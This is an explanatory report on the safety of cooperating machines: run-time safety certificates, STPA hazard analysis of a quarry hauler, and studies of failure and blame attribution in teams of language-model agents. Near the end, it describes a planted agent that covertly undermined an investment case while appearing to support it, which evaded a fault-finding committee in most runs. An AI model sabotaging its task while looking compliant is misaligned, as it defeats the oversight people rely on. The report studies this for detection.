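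These certificates are an extract from a larger file that Reich and colleagues call a digital dependability identity. The file contains a machine's safety claims, the analyses that support them, and the machine's demands on others, with formal links between each claim and its evidence. Engineers create the file during design, assessors certify it when the machine goes on sale, and the maker updates it afterwards. If the maker changes a speed sensor, the links should identify the claims that need rechecking. The trucks carry only the guarantees, demands and checks, so each maker can have its implementation certified separately and does not have to show a competitor how its brakes work.

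Reich and colleagues took the design from the hazard to the finished certificates but did not report a road test. Their work makes it plausible that engineers can derive such certificates systematically. Only trials could show how often a real platoon would keep its short gap, or whether the change to "no safe platooning" would go smoothly in traffic. Fraunhofer IESE offers tools and software libraries for companies that want to use ConSerts, but gives no examples of products that use them in service.

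### Cooperation without an integrator

Reich and colleagues could make the follower responsible for the gap because they designed both certificates. By contrast, SafeCOP, a European research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, assumed that no single party has overall responsibility for a group of cooperating machines. Pop, Scholle and colleagues explained in *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication* that the companies involved may be competitors reluctant to reveal their designs. The project had 28 partners in six countries and a budget of about 11 million euros.

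In SafeCOP's approach, company A writes a safety case for the joint function by combining full evidence about its own machine with whatever companies B and C make public about theirs. The result is a "conditional safety case", which is valid only while B's and C's machines meet A's demands. Before the machines cooperate, a program called the Runtime Manager checks that their software is compatible and their settings are within limits the engineers fixed in advance. It then monitors the joint function and switches it off if something abnormal happens or a demand is no longer met.

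The Runtime Manager can fail if it shares a computer with less carefully written software that uses up the memory or crashes the machine. Pop and colleagues therefore required strict separation between the two. They noted that AUTOSAR, a software platform for cars, provides such separation, while ROS, a popular platform for robots, does not. SafeCOP also planned an extra layer on top of existing radio protocols to protect messages from accidental or deliberate corruption.

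In one of the five planned demonstrators, a pair of robots would wheel an ordinary hospital bed through crowded corridors without hitting anyone with the bed or themselves. Two trucks in a platoon can still drive separately when their joint function is switched off, but neither robot can move the bed alone, so a lost link could strand a patient in the corridor. A fallback would have to include some way for a person to move the bed, such as a handle and a porter. Pop and colleagues described the demonstrators as plans, so their paper can support claims about the approach's design but not about its performance.

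SafeCOP built on the modular safety case, which divides the safety argument into connected parts. The module for the hospital's cart might rely on the claim that a lift door never closes on a robot, and refer to the lift's module for the evidence. If the lift company changes its door sensor, engineers can revise the lift's module and leave the cart's alone, as long as the claim still holds. If this works, it saves a good deal of money, because Pop and colleagues say certification adds 25 to 100 per cent to the cost of development, and in some cases ten times as much.

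Some machines change how they are connected while they run. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a computer should rebuild the safety case when this happens. For example, a robot's obstacle-mapping function might consist of a distance sensor, a program that detects obstacles and a program that draws the map. Each of these services has its own safety module, and another module contains the argument that the combination is safe. If the sensor fails and one on a neighbouring robot could replace it, the system assembles the modules for the new arrangement, checks the resulting argument and rejects the arrangement if the argument does not hold.

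Mirzaei and colleagues illustrated the scheme with two robots in a factory. It depends on the argument for each basic service staying valid when the connections change. That assumption is reasonable for the failure rate of a distance sensor, but less so for a claim that depends on the surroundings. In the hospital's corridor, the modules for the cart and the cabinet could both remain correct while the two robots blocked each other's way. The computer can check for this blockage only if someone has anticipated it and written a module about the pair.

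### Conditions nobody foresaw

Every certificate written in advance has the same difficulty. Kabir and Papadopoulos argue in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that methods based on prepared contracts or assurance cases apply mostly where engineers can foresee all possible arrangements and situations, and that this is impossible for a typical group of cooperating systems.

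Fallback levels answer part of this objection. Engineers do not have to foresee why a message is late, because the follower checks only whether it is late. Sabotage, heavy rain and a broken aerial all lead to the same safe response. But the fallback works only if the unexpected event affects something the trucks check. Reich and colleagues' certificates do not check the brakes, because the design assumes a worst case for them. Suppose the follower picks up an unusually heavy load and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. With the earlier numbers, it needs about 12 metres more to stop. Every check still passes, so the certificate still allows the shorter gap.

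Kabir and Papadopoulos propose giving each machine a reasoning program that assesses each arrangement as it arises. Their example is a production line with three robots, each of which can drill a hole, insert a screw or tighten it. Every workpiece must go through these steps in order, with a different robot doing each one. If one robot's drill breaks, it may be able to swap jobs with another. The reasoning program receives a report of which tools still work and which job each robot has, then decides whether the line can continue as it is, could continue with the jobs rearranged, or must stop.

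The paper reports six hypothetical test cases. In one, two of the robots could only tighten screws, so no rearrangement would help, and the program correctly decided that the line should stop. In another, all the robots had lost some tools but could still do their assigned jobs, and the program correctly let the line continue.

The example does not show that the program can deal with truly unforeseen situations. Each of the three robots has three tools that may or may not work, which gives 8³ = 512 combinations, and the robots can still share out the three jobs in 247 of them. An engineer could have listed all 512 beforehand. The program also checks only one requirement, the order of the steps, which a person had to specify. Someone getting a finger caught in the drill would not violate that requirement. The reply is therefore useful where the hazards are known but the possible arrangements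 are too numerous to list, and much weaker where nobody has thought of the hazard.

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, go further and want machines to continuously assess their own abilities and the dangers around them, and to plan accordingly. A truck with this capability might detect that it is heavily loaded and lengthen the gap. But load would first have to be identified as a risk factor, and Schneider and colleagues list identifying relevant risk factors among the unsolved problems. They also describe current safety standards as insufficient guidance for cooperative automated systems, because those standards date from a time when most systems were closed and had little automation. A company that wants to use run-time certificates therefore has to persuade its assessors largely on the merits of its own argument.

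Certificates are easiest to justify where the participants belong to one industry with common rules. Farm machinery is a good candidate. A baler from one company may control the speed of a tractor from another, but it can send the tractor only a limited set of commands. The two machines can also finish their checks before they start moving, whereas cars that meet at a junction have no time to stop and compare certificates.

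### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Car ferries in Washington state were once stuck because rental cars could not drive off them. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the crews had to wait for tow trucks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this as an example of a system that fails although its parts work as their designers intended.

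Another example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs, sensors produced signals like those of a landing, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs would produce such signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements.

Methods that look for failed components can miss accidents like these. According to Leveson and Thomas, such methods work only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does with the others, no feedback loops connect the parts, and analysts can examine the interactions in pairs. Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Some parts of a system, including people, command others and receive information back, and analysts look for commands that could lead to harm.

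Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they use four guide phrases to identify when it would be unsafe. The table applies these phrases to the command that makes the invented follower brake.

| Guide phrase | How the "brake" command could be unsafe |
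|---|---|
| Not provided | The follower runs into the leader |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The follower brakes for no reason, and a car runs into it from behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes after 1.5 seconds, when the follower has used 33 metres of the gap |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The follower releases its brakes while the leader is still slowing down |

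The analysts call each entry an unsafe control action. Finally, they work out what could cause each one. Even with no broken parts, the command might be late because the radio channel is congested or the driver is looking at a map.

The method starts from commands, so analysts can apply it to a component whose inner workings they do not understand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for the most advanced AI models for this reason, and because some hazards come from the system around the model. In the hospital, an analyst could list "send the medicine cabinet to bay 4" as a command from the chatbot and ask when it would be unsafe, such as when bay 4 is empty. The hospital could then add a check against the list of occupied beds without knowing why the language model might make the mistake.

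*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that STPA is widely used in fields including aviation, cars, railways and defence. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods did and many more, at lower cost. This is a strong claim from people who promote the method, and the handbook deliberately omits most references, directing readers to workshop presentations for details of some of the comparisons. Wide use shows that engineers find STPA practical, but it doesn't show how many accidents the method has prevented.

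### A driverless hauler in a quarry

In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat tried STPA on a system closer to the hospital's. In the Electric Site research project, eight driverless haulers carried crushed rock between two crushers in a quarry, while people drove the excavator and the wheel loader that filled them. A central server called Fleet Control gave the haulers their tasks. An operator could also take over a single hauler by remote control, for example to remove it for repair.

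The study concentrated on this change of control. The losses to prevent were injury, death and equipment damage, and the hazards included a hauler coming too close to people or entering a dangerous area. To take over a hauler, the operator sends a request to Fleet Control. If Fleet Control accepts, it commands the hauler to leave automatic mode and respond to the remote control. When the operator hands the hauler back, Fleet Control commands it to return to automatic mode.

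Baumgart and colleagues applied the guide phrases to each message and found 15 unsafe control actions in their first session. For example, if the remote control sends a request by accident, a hauler may leave Fleet Control's supervision without the operator knowing. If Fleet Control tells a hauler to change modes without a request, the hauler may be moving with nobody in control. But a late request only annoys the operator. These are useful results for a simplified diagram, and an analysis of failed components might not have produced them.

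Baumgart and Punnekkat's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, practical guidance published by the University of York, reports that STPA can miss combinations of messages, failures that spread, and machines that disagree about what mode they are in, because it examines one control action at a time. The control diagram shows the messages between the machines but not their modes.

To look for such disagreements, Baumgart and colleagues added a Petri net, a diagram in which circles represent states and a token marks the current one. Tokens move when certain conditions hold. They drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote control and Fleet Control, connected them, and simulated the combined net with different message delays. One simulation deadlocked with tokens in the hauler's net for both automatic and remote mode. A real hauler could not be in both modes, but the result led them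 to a sequence of events that could put it in the wrong one.

The sequence starts when the operator hands back a hauler by mistake and immediately asks for it again. Suppose, with invented timings, that Fleet Control sends "return to automatic", which takes 0.8 seconds to arrive, and 0.3 seconds later sends "obey the remote control", which takes 0.2 seconds. The hauler receives the remote-control message at 0.5 seconds and the automatic one at 0.8, so it ends up in automatic mode while Fleet Control and the operator both expect it to be under remote control. The operator might then walk towards a machine that is about to drive away, even though each message was correct when Fleet Control sent it.

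Baumgart and colleagues suggest adding confirmations for critical messages, extra states and safe states. Fleet Control could also number its commands so that the hauler would ignore old commands that arrive late.

An experienced analyst might have found this problem with ordinary STPA, because one of the guide phrases includes "out of order". But the analyst would still have to think of the other message, the delay and the operator's mistake together, whereas the simulation can produce that combination without anyone having thought of it. The Petri net is therefore a sensible addition to STPA, but this example does not prove that STPA is unsuitable for such systems.

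The addition also has limits. Baumgart and colleagues modelled only one hauler and simplified its states. They found it hard to argue that the connected net was correct, because they had to adjust it to make the normal sequence work, and such adjustments can introduce errors. The net would grow quickly as haulers were added. If the hauler, its remote control and Fleet Control's record of it had two states each, one hauler would have 8 joint states, and eight haulers would have 8⁸, or about 17 million. The researchers found the dangerous sequence in a simulation of a demonstration project, so the study does not show how often haulers end up in the wrong mode in a working quarry.

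Other studies have been more favourable to STPA. *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA* found it valuable for discussions early in the design of a site with an automatic drill rig. The proposals included clearer signs of the rig's mode and a better view of the site, to keep people from approaching the rig unintentionally while it was working. These changes would also help with the mode confusion at the quarry, although they would protect people by informing them, not by correcting the hauler's state.

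Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, respond more directly to the criticism that STPA suits only unchanging systems. They extended STPA to systems that alter their own behaviour while running, and applied the extension to three systems from published research. They concluded that engineers can use the extended method for such systems if they analyse the possible adaptations during design. This helps with changes that the designers built in, but an unannounced supplier update would still require a new analysis.

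Engineers can use more than one method. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report*, from the project behind the quarry study, includes a separate analysis of quarry production that used guide words and fault trees, two much older techniques.

### When other owners refuse access

An analysis of the whole system also needs information about every part of it. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat's earlier paper, *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018), stresses that machines with individual safety certificates can still be unsafe together. Baumgart worked for Volvo Construction Equipment, a company behind the Electric Site project, and in the quarry study the same three researchers could describe the states of the hauler, the remote control and the server. But where the machines belong to competitors, a situation the study did not test, the companies may refuse to share the information an analyst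 needs to find the hazards between them.

Analysts may need less information from owners than the owners fear. The quarry diagram contained only a handful of messages, and the extended method needed a few states for each machine, not its source code. Baumgart and colleagues also modelled each machine separately and left open connections for the others. In principle, each owner could supply a small model of its machine, and an integrator could join the models.

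An owner may leave out something important because it seems to concern nobody else. Baumgart and colleagues found that they needed to know whether a hauler was still active when Fleet Control released it, but the control diagram did not show this. An owner could honestly provide a model with just two states, "automatic" and "remote", and still conceal the hazard because the model would omit the same information.

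If an owner refuses to supply even a small model, the others can assume the worst about its machine. They might assume it could stop or turn at any moment and keep their own machines well away from it. This is safe if the assumption is pessimistic enough, but, like the 41-metre gap, it prevents the machines from working closely together. The others can also exclude the machine. A hospital or a quarry company can do that, or make the information a condition of purchase, because it decides which machines enter its site. Truck owners who meet on a public road have no such power over one another. Reid and colleagues made the same point about software agents, for which the available controls depend on who governs them.

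Whole-system analysis and run-time certificates can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Engineers have to know the hazards before they can write a certificate's conditions. Reich and colleagues list STPA among the techniques for identifying them, although they chose fault trees for the trucks. In the quarry, the analysis could supply a condition that engineers might otherwise miss: a hauler may move only while its own record of its mode matches Fleet Control's. The machines could compare the two records several times a second, and the hauler could stop whenever they differed or one failed to arrive. The check would still work after a supplier changed the radio or the server's software, provided that the new software reported the mode correctly, but it would not reveal any new hazards the update introduced.

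## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

The quarry's machines could compare their records of a hauler's mode because each record held one of two values. Language-model agents usually send each other ordinary sentences, and two sentences can agree while both are wrong. To study how errors spread through these messages, researchers have given teams of agents tasks with known answers and recorded everything the agents sent. Most of the tasks come from coding, web research or exams, where mistakes hurt nobody and researchers can repeat a run with one thing changed.

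### How a guess becomes a fact

Many teams divide the work among a planner, a worker and a checker. Suppose the hospital replaces its chatbot with such a team. Its planner turns requests into delivery instructions, and is separate from the route planner that directs the robots. Shortly after midnight, a nurse types "blood to theatre 2 by six". The theatre's only operation that day starts at 06:30, but the planner writes "Deliver blood to theatre 2 by 18:00". The worker books a cabinet for 17:40. The checker confirms that 17:40 is earlier than 18:00 and approves the booking, so the surgeon has no blood when the operation is due to start.

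The planner guessed a time because the request was ambiguous, but the plan doesn't record that it guessed, so the worker has no reason to doubt the time. The checker correctly finds that the booking matches the plan, but it doesn't compare the booking with the request. Someone who later reads the plan, the booking and the approval could easily take them as three separate pieces of evidence for the time, although all three depend on the planner's guess.

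*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident figure anyway.

A common remedy is a structured handoff, in which each agent passes on its work in a fixed format, like the order form with named fields. The planner would still have entered 18:00, so the form would also need a field showing whether the nurse stated the time or the planner inferred it. The checker would then have to return to the original request whenever the planner had inferred the time. Even then, the planner could label a guess as a stated time.

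### What goes wrong in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven open-source systems built on large language models (LLMs). Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. Another, Magentic-One, handles general tasks on the web and in files. Six of the systems, running on models from 2024, had failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent. The tasks differed between systems, so these rates cannot be used to rank them.

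The researchers collected more than 200 traces, which are records of single runs, averaging over 15,000 lines each. Human annotators read them and named each kind of failure they found. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately and agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement). They merged, split and rewrote the definitions, tried again on other traces, and eventually reached 0.88. The final list had 14 kinds of failure in three classes.

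| Class | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | An agent repeats a step or disobeys the task's instructions | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent does not ask about an unclear request, or withholds information | 37% |
| Verification | A check is missing, incomplete or wrong | 21% |

A later version of the study covers 1,642 traces and gives similar shares of about 44, 32 and 24 per cent.

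The midnight order would count in two classes, because the planner did not ask what "six" meant and the checker's comparison was incomplete. The shares therefore measure how often each kind of failure appears, not how many runs would have succeeded without it. The study also has no matching traces from single agents. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or misread its instructions, so only some of these failures result from using a team.

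Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models will not solve the problem, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They tried clearer roles and different team structures, which improved ChatDev's results by 15.6 per cent but did not make it reliable. This shows that team design matters, but not how much a better model would have helped.

Annotators can also agree closely when the list they use is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63 per cent belonged to types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list, although that list divided coordination failures more finely. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in the original systems shared a workspace and a program that directed them. Some failures arise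 only when agents serve different owners and keep information private, as the hospital's agent and the wholesaler's would.

Cemri and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o1, to label traces in bulk, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. Such judges can miss many failures. In *MASIF* (2026), a newer model labelled 1,828 traces for "implicit failures", and two people then audited 45 of them. They found 21 failures that the model had missed, in 11 of the traces. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so the audit probably missed some too.

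### How often later agents repair a bad plan

A planner's mistake matters less if a later agent usually corrects it. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured such corrections with multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing it, and a critic reviewed the result. A "flawed plan" in this experiment is therefore a wrong first answer. Barrak formed eight teams from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave them 127 programming questions, 283 logic questions and 263 questions from standardised exams.

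Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired errors at rates between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the model and role. These rates seem to be shares of all questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly, so they understate how often errors were repaired. For the exam questions, the table gives a more informative comparison, between the number of flawed plans and the number of wrong final answers. Its last column is calculated from Barrak's accuracy figures.

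| Planner | Questions attempted | Flawed plans | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 | 57 |

A final answer is wrong either because no agent repaired a flawed plan or because a later agent spoiled a good one. When GPT-4o planned, it produced 213 flawed plans and its teams gave 84 wrong final answers, so later agents must have repaired at least 129 of those plans, or 61 per cent. The minimum was 19 plans, or 18 per cent, when Claude planned, and one plan when Gemini did. Repair also depended on the subject. On the logic questions, GPT-4o produced 162 flawed plans and its teams gave 136 wrong final answers, so the minimum fell to 26 repaired plans, or 16 per cent.

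A likely explanation is that a strong planner's remaining mistakes are on questions that the other agents also find hard. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs. Two of the three teams with Gemini as planner also had weaker models among the later agents, and these had little chance of correcting it. Replacing the planner helped more than checking its work. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong on 40 per cent of the exam questions, and Gemini's were wrong on 7 per cent.

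### When a team beats a single agent

The best teams did only slightly better than the best model alone. Gemini alone answered 243 of the 263 exam questions correctly, and a team of three Geminis answered 246. On the logic questions, Gemini alone got 239 right and the team got 241, and on the programming questions both got 126 out of 127. Differences of two or three questions could easily be due to chance. Barrak puts the cost of the more elaborate teams at two to three times that of a simple single-model set-up, and they could take 20 to 25 seconds to answer.

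GPT-4o, a weaker model, gained more from working in a team. Alone, it answered 44 per cent of the exam questions correctly, while three copies with structured handoffs answered 77 per cent correctly.

Without structured handoffs, a team could be much worse than its best member. On the programming questions, the last agent largely determined the result. Teams ending with Gemini scored 99 per cent, those ending with GPT-4o scored 72 or 73 per cent, and those ending with Claude scored between 61 and 64 per cent. When Gemini planned, Claude executed and GPT-4o reviewed, the team answered 91 questions correctly, 35 fewer than Gemini alone, probably because the last two agents discarded correct answers.

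With structured handoffs, this team answered 126 questions correctly. Barrak credits the handoffs with gains of up to 36 percentage points. The largest gain was on the programming questions, where a team of three Claudes rose from 61 to 98 per cent, but it probably had another cause. Claude's first answers in the structured teams were already 96 per cent correct before any other agent had seen them, whereas Claude alone had scored 54 per cent. Something other than the handoff must have improved those first answers, perhaps the instructions or the required answer format.

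The mixed team's results are better evidence for structured handoffs. Under the structured procedure, GPT-4o's first answers to the programming questions were about 89 per cent correct, but the team's final answers, which GPT-4o reviewed last, were 99 per cent correct. GPT-4o must have kept some correct answers that it would not have found alone.

A fair comparison would also give the single agent as many attempts as the team has members. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) reviews earlier work on agents that debate their answers. In that work, debate improved accuracy on some tests, but a single agent with good instructions matched the best discussion methods on most reasoning tasks. Debate also did not reliably beat asking one model several times and combining its answers.

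### Why extra checkers may not be independent

Suppose each of three checkers judges an order correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the hospital follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of the time. If two checkers always repeat the verdict of the third, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single checker.

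Checkers that run on the same model may make the same mistake even if they don't communicate, because a model that reads "six" as the evening once will tend to do so again. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared part is the model. Barrak's logic questions provide a possible example. A team of three GPT-4os gave 81 wrong answers, while a team in which Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o gave 55. If GPT-4o's 162 flawed plans were split evenly, each team started with 81, so the copies of GPT-4o made no net repairs and the other models repaired about a third. But Claude and Gemini were also better at logic than GPT-4o, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from using different models rather than better ones.

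*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) made a fairer comparison by using three answers in each case. Models were asked to find the faulty steps in failed runs, and each result was scored by how well it matched a ranking from human experts, with 1 as a perfect score. On the longer runs, three answers from one model scored at most 0.44, while one answer from each of three models scored between 0.48 and 0.50, depending on the mix. Repeated answers from GPT-5.1 also disagreed with one another much less than answers from different models did. Mixing models therefore helps, but a gain of a few hundredths does not suggest that their errors are independent.

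Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. In an experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, mutual criticism suppressed one agent's correct minority view. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents conform and seek consensus much as people do. They also cite an older result that a majority vote's advantage over individual voters weakens as the votes become correlated. A checker that sees another's approval before forming its own view may therefore add little.

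### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a team to fail, so that developers know which agent to change. The best-known test of automatic attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run, and a program scores a point when its answer matches theirs. According to In and colleagues, earlier studies found that models performed almost at random at naming the step.

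The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible for developers to attribute reliably. If the hospital's log shows only "Deliver blood by 18:00", an investigator cannot tell whether the planner misread the nurse or copied a wrong time from someone else.

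Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, the agents' instructions and a runnable copy of the system. The runs come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task; Magentic-One; and SWE-Agent, a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts are counted separately. The tasks were general questions, web research and software repairs. The table gives the accuracy of five methods, all with access to the task's correct answer.

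| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Halve the trace repeatedly to narrow the search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Read one step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Let an agent search the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Let an agent search, then rerun the system to test its suspicions | 66.7% | 33.3% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, the searching agent identified the correct agent in 54 per cent of cases, down from 66, and the correct step in 17 per cent, down from 30. Better records therefore helped far more than rerunning the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well as the underlying model, while the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse.

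Even with complete records, the searching agent named the right step only about 30 per cent of the time. Without the task's correct answer, which the hospital might not know at first, it named the right agent 59 per cent of the time and the right step 26 per cent of the time.

### One trace with two culprits

These scores also depend on what counts as the right answer. Suppose the hospital gives its checker one more duty, which is to compare each booking with the theatre list. The trace of the midnight order might then be:

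1. The nurse asks for blood in theatre 2 "by six".
2. The planner retrieves the theatre list, which shows one operation, at 6.30 in the morning.
3. The planner writes "Deliver blood by 18:00".
4. The worker books a cabinet for 17:40.
5. The checker approves the booking without comparing it with the theatre list.
6. The operation starts without blood.

Barrak's rule attributes a failure to the earliest stage whose mistake remains uncorrected at the end. The planner made a mistake at step 3 that neither the worker nor the checker corrected, so the rule attributes the failure to the planner.

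Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, failure is not inevitable until that agent misses it. The system could still recover after step 3, because the checker was supposed to consult the list. The culprit is therefore the checker, at step 5. If the checker's only job had been to check that the booking form was complete, their rule, too, would have identified the planner as the culprit.

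The facts are the same under both rules, and correcting either step would have saved the delivery. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each agent would have the full degree of responsibility. Barrak's rule assigns blame to the source of the error, while Chen and colleagues' rule also considers the tasks that the designers assigned. Since software agents cannot hold duties in Porter and colleagues' sense, an investigator who blames the checker should ask who wrote its instructions and whether it could open the list.

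The choice of rule can change a program's score considerably. Suppose an early agent made the first mistake in each of 100 failed runs, and a checker missed its chance to correct it in 40 of them. A program that always names the agent that made the first mistake would score 100 per cent under Barrak's rule and 60 per cent under Chen and colleagues'. It would be equally useful to a developer in either case, because the developer would probably want to correct both agents.

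### Agents that vote on who failed

An outside judge has to read the whole trace and understand every agent's job to find the cause of a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the agents that did the task could find the cause themselves. In their procedure, POIROT, each agent reviews its own work and what it saw of the others' work. The agents then read one another's reviews and ask questions. Each agent votes in private for whichever components it considers at fault, and the program adds up the votes. A self-accusation counts slightly more than an accusation against one other component.

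The researchers compared this committee with a single model that read everything, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two sizes of the open model GPT-OSS. The accuracies are for identifying the faulty component, because the committee does not name a step. On 121 runs from Who&When, the committee's full procedure was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model used, and the single model was right 31 to 41 per cent of the time.

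The researchers also planted faults in two more specialised systems. One imitates a clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children, using invented patients. In some runs, the diagnosing doctor's agent misreported a patient's pain, and in others, a sensor gave false readings. The single judge almost never traced a fault to the doctor's agent, which acts first. In the 180 runs that involved this agent, the single judge identified the faulty components correctly 3 times and the committee 45 times. The single judge usually blamed a later agent or found no fault.

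The other system uses twelve agents to imitate a trading firm. The agents voted on the same recorded runs at different stages of the procedure. The table shows how often the committee named the right component.

| Model | Single judge | Agents vote after reviewing alone | Agents vote after reading all reviews | Agents vote after questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 36% | 67% |
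| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 54% | 50% |

Sharing the reviews cut accuracy by between 13 and 49 percentage points. One feed in the trading data had a harmless oddity in that it reported financial results from after the simulated date. Many agents mentioned this, but when they voted alone, most of those that accused anyone chose the fault they considered most serious. After reading that others had also flagged the analyst that used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes. If eight agents vote for the real culprit and then all add the analyst, both have eight votes, and one more vote against the analyst would convict the wrong agent.

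The single judge also tended to blame this analyst, accusing it in 146 of the 255 runs where another agent was at fault. The committee did better while its members worked separately, but sharing their reviews exposed them to the same distraction.

The effect was much weaker in the clinic and on Who&When, where sharing also made the agents more unanimous but did not significantly change their accuracy. Neither had an oddity as conspicuous as the one in the trading data. The clinic's agents became 13 to 16 points less accurate when they questioned one another. The experiment therefore shows only that sharing can make a committee agree on the wrong culprit, especially when something harmless attracts everyone's attention.

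Agents that reviewed their own work and then voted independently beat the single judge with every model and in every system. But the scoring may favour the voting agents. POIROT uses the true number of faulty components to decide how many of the highest-scoring ones to name. The single judge's answer has to match exactly, so it is marked wrong if it names the faulty agent and one that was not at fault. This does not affect the comparison between voting before and after sharing, because the researchers counted the votes the same way in both cases.

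Both approaches failed on one kind of fault, in which the researchers planted an agent that was supposed to argue for an investment but undermined the case while appearing to make it. The full committee identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. In a hospital, a checker that produces plausible reports while letting errors through might be just as hard to find.

### Is there a single correct culprit?

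Researchers who plant a failure know which component they altered, but for a natural failure there may be no comparable fact to discover. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts separately reviewed 289 traces from Magentic-One and from teams assembled automatically by Captain-Agent, marking every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 per cent were marked by all three and 56 per cent by only one. In one illustration, an agent starts with code. One analyst considers this a mistake because they expected a web search first, while another finds it acceptable.

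In and colleagues conclude that models appeared to perform poorly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one answer where several may be reasonable. Their test ranks steps by how many experts marked them, then compares that ranking with the model's. It does not measure agent-level or step-level accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer traces and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing.

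Experts can disagree because some mark more steps than others, so disagreement among three experts does not prove that all their answers are equally good. If two experts marked the same two steps, and a third marked those and four more, two-thirds of the marked steps would have only one vote, even though all three agreed on the most important ones. Ranking scores and accuracy are also on different scales, so a higher ranking score does not by itself show that the models are better than Who&When suggested.

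Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a definite rule and required them to choose one agent and one step. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. A rule can therefore make experts more consistent, but the midnight order shows that applying two clear rules can lead to different culprits. Missing inputs explain part of the poor performance on Who&When, whether or not In and colleagues' objection is correct.

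Developers can repair a system without settling this dispute. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes may interact, and a hospital could likewise list the steps that would each have prevented the harm. Naming a single culprit makes a benchmark easier to score, but if an accident report named only the checker, the planner might go uncorrected and make the same guess the next night.

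### From test traces to a hospital ward

Test traces are good for comparing designs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues held the recorded trading runs and the agents' reviews constant, so they could attribute the committee's worse performance to sharing. A hospital could run a similar test before using a team of agents, by planting ambiguous times and empty bays in a copy of its ordering system and counting how many the checker caught.

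The same traces cannot be used to estimate how often a team would harm a patient. Chen and colleagues' benchmark contains only the 220 of 380 runs that failed, and the designers chose the tasks. An accuracy score also counts a wrong exam answer and a missing unit of blood equally. The clinic is closer to a safety-critical use, but its patients are invented and the researchers chose its faults. Nobody knows whether real errors would be as easy to find.

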